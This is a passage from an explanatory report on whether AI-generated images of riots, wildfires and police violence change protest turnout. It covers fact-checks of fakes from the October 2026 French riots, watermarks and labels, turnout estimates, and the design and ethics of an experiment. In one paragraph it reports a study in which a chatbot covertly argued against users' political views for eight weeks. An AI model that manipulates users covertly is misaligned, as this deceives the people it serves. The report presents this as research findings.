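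Sceptics may well have written most of the negative comments. In a separate classification, 81% of all comments treated the visuals as misinformation, either questioning them or warning other people. The researchers also read the comments for themes and found that the visuals mainly evoked sadness and sympathy for the victims. Many people were moved at first, then felt deceived when they learned that AI had made the visuals.

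The claim about public fear is based on an American news report that the paper cites in its introduction, so it isn't a finding of the study.

The researchers also judged the emotional tone of the visuals themselves, classing 44 as conveying subdued emotions such as sympathy and hope, and 31 as conveying intense ones such as fear, panic and anger. Intense visuals were therefore a minority even among fakes that had attracted fact-checkers' attention.

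Elhosary and colleagues count more than 8 million likes on the posts, although one post accounts for about a third of them. The averages they report fit 92 posts rather than 83, so the exact figures need checking. Likes also don't show who was frightened, and the sample can't show how people react to fakes that nobody has exposed.

### The French riots of October 2026

France had another wave of unrest in October 2026, this time with convincing image generators widely available. The most discussed fake appeared to show an elderly couple in their underwear on a Paris street after rioters had robbed and stripped them.

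In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers traces the picture to an Israeli account that posted it on X on 17 October, the day of the riots. The director of the news site Infos-Israel.News told the BBC that her team had made it with ChatGPT. The original post was flagged as AI-generated, but other people shared the picture without the flag.

By 19 October, one post with an AI-generated picture of an elderly couple, said to have been stripped and robbed during riots in France, had passed 3 million views. That figure comes from EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026), which cites the French broadcaster TF1. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no information to support the story. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) also found no official report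 of such an attack.

At least two other fakes circulated:

- An aerial view showed the Eiffel Tower surrounded by fires and smoke. Turcev (2026), in *Cette image aérienne de Paris en feu*, identified it as AI-generated. An Australian man used it in a video about the riots and said that it looked like the apocalypse. The picture leaves out the Seine, which runs past the tower.
- Another picture showed protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) describes it as widely shared and points out several visual glitches.

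#### Whether the fakes could have added to the unrest

The picture of the couple can't have started the riots, because it made sense only as a scene from them, but it could have affected what happened afterwards. *French protests spark wave of fake content and online disinformation* (Kliszcz, 2026), published on 22 October, describes damage in French cities over "recent weeks", so the unrest lasted more than one evening.

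None of the fact-checks examines whether the fakes changed turnout. To find out, researchers would need to compare towns, as the Instagram study of the 2023 riots did. View counts are not enough, because three million views may include the same person several times, and many of the viewers lived abroad. The Australian who shared the picture, for example, was too far away for it to affect whether they joined a riot in Paris.

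Pictures also tend to follow events. In *Computer Vision for Protest Analysis*, Scholz (2025) analysed about 22,000 images from 13 periods of protest. The images helped to track escalation on the same day but only marginally improved predictions for the next day. A surge in frightening pictures on the night of a riot is therefore weak evidence that the next night will be worse.

*Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) reports that the picture shocked many users. The Australian called the supposed attack humiliating for the couple and for Western civilisation, which sounds more like outrage at the rioters than fear. A viewer who believed the picture would have had little reason to join the rioters, but might have wanted more police on the streets or a protest against the riots. If such a picture ever did add to unrest, it seems more likely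 to do so by making a crowd angry enough to seek revenge than by frightening people into marching.

The picture of Paris on fire comes closer to what Mehta and Buntain meant by a fear-inducing image. But the people most able to join the unrest were in Paris, where they could easily see that the city was not burning, so the picture may have frightened viewers abroad more.

Fake images of violent protesters could reduce turnout. In *How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics*, Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo argue that violence by protesters makes protest seem riskier and less appealing, so crowds should shrink the next day. They wrote about real violence, but a parent deciding whether to take her children to a march may know only what she has seen on her phone, so a convincing fake could deter her just as effectively.

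#### What the cases show about generators

The French pictures don't show that generators produce frightening images unasked. Nobody has published the prompt for the picture of the couple, but it very likely asked for elderly people in distress. People who want to shock an audience can get frightening images from any generator that follows instructions, so a bias towards fear would help them little.

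People can also spread frightening images without a generator. Kliszcz notes that some of the content presented as showing the 2026 protests reportedly came from protests in earlier years. With a new caption, a real video of burning cars from 2023 can frighten people in 2026, and it won't contain generator errors such as a man with two heads or a bridge in the wrong place. If AI-generated fakes had been unavailable, some of the people who shared them would presumably have shared old footage instead. The effect of the generators is therefore smaller than the total effect of the fakes, because old footage would have had some of the same effect.

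### When people dismiss real footage

Once people know that AI can fake a photograph, anyone who dislikes a real one can claim it is fake. Researchers often call this the liar's dividend.

In August 2024, Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, held a rally in an aircraft hangar at Detroit's main airport. Donald Trump claimed that there had been no crowd and that a photograph showing one was AI-generated. The Harris campaign replied that the photograph was real. News outlets had estimated the crowd at about 15,000, according to GZERO Media's *Trump's crowd size lies get an AI upgrade*.

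A claim like Trump's makes the crowd seem smaller and the movement weaker to those who believe it, much as the altered photographs did in the Konstanz experiment. Making such a claim is also easier than altering a photograph, because it requires no software and leaves no fake for fact-checkers to examine.

Dismissing real footage as AI-generated may matter more when the footage shows police violence. The 2023 riots followed videos that contradicted the police account of Nahel Merzouk's death. If officials had called the videos AI-generated and half the public had believed the claim for two days, there might have been less outrage and fewer people on the streets. But people who trusted the videos would have had another reason to be furious, and proof that officials had lied could have set off a larger protest later.

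Dismissing genuine images as fake can also make unrest harder to calm. If a rumour spreads that police killed a protester, and the police release a genuine video of him leaving the station unharmed, people who assume the video is fake may keep protesting. Doubt about images can therefore increase or reduce unrest, depending on what the real footage shows.

In the wildfire study, 81% of the comments treated the visuals as misinformation. These comments were correct, because all of the visuals were AI-generated, so the figure doesn't measure how often people dismiss real footage. To measure that, researchers would need to collect the comments on genuine pictures from the same fires.

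### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a signal inside an image that shows where the image came from. Google's watermark, SynthID, changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. The fact-checkers found it in the picture of the elderly couple, the view of Paris on fire and the scene with Palestinian flags. OpenAI's verification tool and Google's detector both identified the picture of the couple as made with OpenAI software, so the watermark now helps identify images from more than one company.

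The SynthID watermark made it easier to prove that the pictures were fake, but it did not stop them from spreading. People scrolling through X don't see the watermark, and most won't upload a picture to a detector before sharing it. Full Fact published its check of the picture of the elderly couple on 21 October, four days after the picture appeared and two days after one post had passed 3 million views.

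Watermarks are also of limited use against false claims that a real image is AI-generated. A SynthID watermark is good evidence that AI made or altered an image, but a missing one doesn't show that the image is real, because some generators don't add it. Harris's campaign could not have used a missing watermark to prove that the crowd in Detroit existed. Photographs and videos of the rally taken by other people are better evidence.

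The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. It also requires organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes, which are realistic but false depictions of people, places or events, to say that the content is artificial. This disclosure rule is lighter for obvious satire and art, and it doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both requirements, although the European Commission later proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

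Such a rule can miss reposts, as the picture of the couple shows. The picture had a watermark, and the first post identified it as AI-generated, which is roughly what the law is meant to achieve. But the visible label disappeared when other people shared it. To label reposts too, a platform would have to check each upload for a watermark and add the label again automatically.

#### Whether a label makes a picture less frightening

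Labels make people more sceptical. In one survey experiment, 877 Germans looked at 12 Instagram-style posts, six of which contained AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. One group saw those six labelled "AI-generated", another saw them labelled "Misleading", and a third saw them without labels. The participants then judged whether the events had really happened.

Both labels reduced belief in the AI-generated pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations, but many people still believed the pictures.

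The labels also made participants slightly more inclined to believe unlabelled pictures. This increase was roughly 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth of the main effect. If a platform labels only some of its AI-generated images, the ones it misses may look a little more trustworthy.

The experiment measured belief but not emotion. The students in the game about overthrowing a regime knew that their horror film was fiction, yet it still raised their fear. A labelled picture of police charging a crowd could frighten people in the same way.

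A label could still change what the viewer does. Someone who thinks the picture is real will believe that police are beating marchers, which is a good reason to stay at home even after the fright has passed. If the label convinces her that the scene never happened, she may feel uneasy for a few minutes but has learned nothing new about the danger. In the wildfire comments, some people's sympathy gave way to anger at whoever had deceived them. A label that appears before anyone has believed or shared the picture might avoid that anger, but a correction two days later probably won't.

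## Estimating the effect of scale and designing a better test

One fake picture from the French riots passed 3 million views within two days. With an audience that size, even a tiny effect on each viewer could matter. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

change in turnout = users × rise in the share who see a fearful image × change in each viewer's chance of attending

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 10 million users. Image generators raise the share who see a fearful image of a protest by 20 percentage points, and seeing one raises a person's chance of attending by 0.1 percentage points. That would add 10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.001, or 2,000, protesters. If seeing the image lowers the chance by the same amount, there would be 2,000 fewer protesters.

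Nobody knows the third number, or even whether it is positive. Doubling the audience would double the effect, whether that is 2,000 more protesters or 2,000 fewer, so better data on the volume of images can't show whether protests would grow or shrink. The effects can also cancel out. If 1.1 million of the 2 million extra viewers become 0.1 percentage points more likely to attend and the other 900,000 become 0.1 points less likely, the net gain is 200 people.

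### Small effects in large audiences

*The impact of digital advertising on turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on 2 million American voters, about the number of extra viewers in the invented example, during the 2020 presidential campaign. A left-leaning group, Acronym, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump. The researchers randomly excluded some voters from the advertisements, which appeared an average of 754 times to each of the others.

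The campaign changed the share who voted by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.17. Among 2 million people, that interval ranges from 6,000 fewer voters to 3,400 more. Even an experiment this large couldn't rule out the hypothetical effect of 0.1 points in either direction.

The average effect combined a 0.4-point rise in voting among people who leaned towards Joe Biden with a 0.3-point fall among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing data on early voting.

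Multiplying a survey experiment's result by a platform's user numbers can badly exaggerate an effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use in everyday life. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever an opportunity arose in conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved them by 0.36.

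On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the survey result was an effect of 21 percentage points and the everyday result was 1 point. For 10 million users, that would mean 2.1 million changed answers based on the survey result, or 100,000 based on the everyday result. The 1-point effect could easily be chance.

The study used text and measured opinions, so its figures don't apply to pictures and protest, but part of the reason for the gap between the covert and survey results probably does. About 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. If the chatbot affected only people who did encounter it, the effect on them was about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still a sixth of the survey result. A passing remark had much less effect than a conversation people were paid to have, and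 a picture that someone scrolls past is more like the passing remark.

### Displacement and repetition

People have limited time to look at pictures, so the second number in the formula should count only the net rise in exposure. *The Terrorism News Beat* (Hoffman, 2025) describes research showing that coverage of larger terrorist attacks tends to push smaller ones out of newspapers. A social media feed has no page limit, but someone who scrolls for 20 minutes still sees some pictures instead of others. If three-quarters of the people counted in the 20-point rise would otherwise have seen a frightening photograph, the net rise is 5 points and the estimate falls from 2,000 protesters to 500.

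A dramatic new picture could also reduce turnout without frightening anyone if it displaces posts with practical details. Casanueva-Artís and colleagues found that posts of this kind had the strongest link to protests and riots.

The formula also treats someone who sees one frightening picture the same as someone who sees forty. In laboratory studies, repetition usually dulls the response. In *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025) showed people the same pictures ten times and asked how they felt each time. In the first of two experiments, with 104 people, reactions to negative pictures started at about 25 on a 30-point scale and fell by 0.45 points per showing, while reactions to positive pictures started at about 20 and fell by 0.63.

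By the tenth showing, the negative pictures had lost about 16% of their strength and the positive ones about 28%. So if people see hopeful and frightening pictures of a movement equally often, the frightening ones may keep more of their strength.

The dulling can also continue over several days. In *The dynamic features of long-term habituation of negative emotions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed 50 male students the same 80 unpleasant pictures every day for a week. They rated the pictures as less negative and less arousing as the week went on. The study had no neutral pictures for comparison, so some of the change may reflect familiarity or boredom. However, in *Comfortably Numb*, Hoffman and Kaire (2020) found that people reacted less strongly the longer they watched a series of videos about terrorism, which suggests that the dulling isn't limited to seeing the same picture again.

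Repetition can also weaken anger. The Association for Psychological Science article *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical* describes an experiment in which 607 people received text messages with headlines about fictional corporate misconduct over 15 days. Repeated headlines made them less angry than new ones did, but they believed the repeated ones more. If pictures work the same way, a fake photograph of police brutality that circulates for two weeks might convince more people but anger fewer.

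Outside the laboratory, repeated exposure may instead make distress build up. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) reviews the three researchers' own surveys and other research on news coverage of violence. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, spending six or more hours a day on coverage of it predicted acute stress more strongly than having been there did. In a study that followed Americans for several years, exposure to coverage of one tragedy predicted more distress, which predicted more exposure to coverage of the next.

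These are correlations, which may arise because anxious people seek out frightening news. Holman and colleagues leave open whether people get used to graphic images or become more sensitive to them. Both could happen, since a familiar picture may lose its force while each new attack gives people another reason to be afraid. None of these studies measured protest, so it isn't clear whether repetition would make the third number in the formula larger or smaller.

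### Targeting and thresholds

People also differ in how they respond. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Signing rose mostly among people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mostly among those who didn't.

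Signing a petition is much easier than marching, and a several-minute conversation differs from a picture. But if pictures work in a similar way, their effect on turnout will depend on how many sympathisers see them. To use invented numbers again, if a picture reached 200,000 sympathisers near a march and raised each one's chance of attending by 1 percentage point, it would add 2,000 people, the same number as in the original example but with a tenth of the audience. An opponent of the march could target the same people with pictures meant to keep them at home.

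Targeting doesn't need to be very detailed. MIT News' *Study* reports on an experiment with political video advertisements, in which choosing the advertisement by one characteristic of the viewer, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more characteristics brought no further benefit. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies tested, and the experiment measured support for a policy rather than action.

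The effect of extra protesters also depends on where they live. Spread over 200 towns, 2,000 people add ten to each march. In one city, they might raise a crowd from 9,000 to 11,000, and if police can contain only 10,000, others may decide it is safe to join, as in the coordination model. Losing 2,000 people from a crowd of 11,000 could have the opposite effect. A sunny afternoon could also bring a crowd above the threshold, so the existence of thresholds is not evidence that pictures have a large effect.

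### An experiment that separates the links

To find the third number, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see either more or less frightening pictures of the same kind of protest, then record who attends a protest. They could recruit adults who sympathise with a cause and live near an upcoming lawful march, in a country where marching is fairly safe. They should ask about political attitudes before showing any pictures, because a picture can change the answers.

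Each participant would see pictures that vary in three ways:

- **Emotion:** frightening, angering or neutral.
- **Origin:** photographs or AI-generated images.
- **Call to action:** a caption with the time, place and travel advice, or one without them.

This makes 12 groups (3 × 2 × 2). The pictures should show the same kind of street, with similar numbers of officers and marchers. In the frightening version, officers might advance through smoke. In the angering version, an officer might shove a marcher who is walking away, and in the neutral version, officers might stand beside the road.

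The match can't be perfect, because the angering picture needs someone to blame and usually a victim, who may also evoke sympathy. Using about ten scenes would stop the result from depending on one picture. The researchers should test and adjust the pictures beforehand until the frightening ones raise fear about as much as the angering ones raise anger. For the photographs, they could use different moments from the same protests and generate a close AI counterpart of each.

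An AI-generated picture can affect people differently because it looks different or because they suspect it is fake. Holman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told some people that gory pictures were not real. Men in particular rated the pictures as less negative when told this, while women rated the supposedly real and fake ones as equally negative. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the end whether they thought the pictures were genuine.

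Participants should also rate their fear, anger, sadness, sympathy and enthusiasm on separate scales. Rating feelings may itself make people dwell on them, so the researchers could ask only a randomly chosen half to do so. Wang and colleagues also measured pupil size and the stress hormone cortisol, but these measures are impractical for thousands of people and don't easily distinguish fear from anger.

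The experiment needs to measure behaviour as well as willingness to act. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much their methods of persuasion changed attitudes and how much they changed petition signing. They had only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation, but their results give no reason to treat attitudes as a substitute for action. Participants could reserve a place on a free coach to the march and scan a code on arrival. Asking them afterwards whether they took part would be risky, because angry people may be more inclined to claim that they did. A follow-up a month later could show whether any effect lasted.

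These measures would show at which step the effect stops. For example, the frightening pictures might raise fear and stated willingness to protest without raising attendance. If they reduce attendance, the cause could be fear or the information that police will be there. To help distinguish these explanations, another group could read the same information in calm words, without a picture.

#### How many people it would need

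Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is as large as they assume, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number needed for a difference in average willingness is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the desired power. For attendance, which either happens or doesn't, the formula uses the proportions who attend in the two groups, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

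people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Willingness higher by 0.2 standard deviations | About 400 |
| Willingness higher by 0.1 standard deviations | About 1,600 |
| Attendance rising from 2% to 3% | About 3,800 |
| Attendance rising from 2% to 2.1% | About 315,000 |

Geise and colleagues had 143 participants. A study that split about that many people into two groups could reliably detect a difference only if it were nearly half a standard deviation or larger.

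Putting 3,800 people in each of the 12 groups would take about 46,000 people. But researchers can compare the three emotions by combining the four groups that share each one, so they need only 3,800 people per emotion, or about 11,400 in total. Using a stricter significance threshold to allow for three comparisons would add about a third. Testing whether a call to action changes the effect of fear by one percentage point would take about four times as many people as testing for an average effect of that size.

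The last row of the table shows the invented example from the start of this section, an effect that would move 2,000 people on a platform of 10 million users. That effect is far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. The experiment could show whether frightening pictures have a large effect on sympathisers, but a null result would not rule out a small one.

### The ethics of frightening people with false pictures

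The frightening pictures could distress some participants. Holman and colleagues advise researchers to screen out people who have mental health diagnoses or have had symptoms. Screening would protect people who may be especially vulnerable, but the study could then underestimate the effect, because it would exclude the most easily frightened people.

Deception is a harder problem, because a false picture of police violence might keep someone from a march she wanted to join, or bring her out because of something that never happened. If attendance falls by 1 percentage point in a group of 3,800, the experiment will have kept 38 people away, which could be noticeable at a small march. Telling participants beforehand that the picture is false would undo much of the effect the researchers want to measure, and telling them after the march would be too late to change whether they went.

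Researchers could reduce the deception by telling participants at the start that some pictures are AI-generated, without saying which. They could also limit the AI-generated pictures to events that happened, so that nobody decides whether to march based on an invented attack. Either choice makes the experiment less like a real encounter with a fake, but that seems acceptable. To study invented violence, researchers could measure willingness to join a fictional march and tell participants immediately afterwards that the pictures were fake.

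Participants might also save and share the fake pictures, so each one should carry a watermark and the researchers should publish a correction. Protest attendance records can be dangerous if police obtain them, so the scanned codes should contain no names, and researchers should not run this version where protesters risk prison.

### What platform data could show

A platform could study the question by choosing users at random and showing them fewer frightening AI-generated pictures of protests for a few weeks, without adding any for anyone else. Aggarwal and colleagues' study used a similar design. Acronym would have shown its advertisements to everyone in the study, so the researchers only withheld them from some people. A platform would have enough users for groups of 315,000.

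Withholding a real photograph of police violence could keep important news from users, so the platform should limit the experiment to pictures that it can identify as AI-generated. It should also ask users for consent, which Facebook did not specifically do before its experiment on emotional contagion.

Even without an experiment, a platform's records would supply the second number in the formula, which nobody outside the company can now measure well. Casanueva-Artís and colleagues could find only about 17.5% of the Instagram activity related to the French protests, and had to infer who was exposed to it. The platform could count how many people in each town saw a picture, how often they saw it and what it replaced in their feeds.

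Attendance would still be difficult to measure, and tracking protesters through their phones would be a serious invasion of privacy. Researchers could instead randomly assign whole towns to see fewer of the pictures, then compare crowd counts without knowing who was there. This design would also capture the effect of people persuading or discouraging their neighbours, which an experiment on separate individuals can miss. But towns differ greatly in how much they protest, so detecting a small effect would require many towns and probably several waves of protest.
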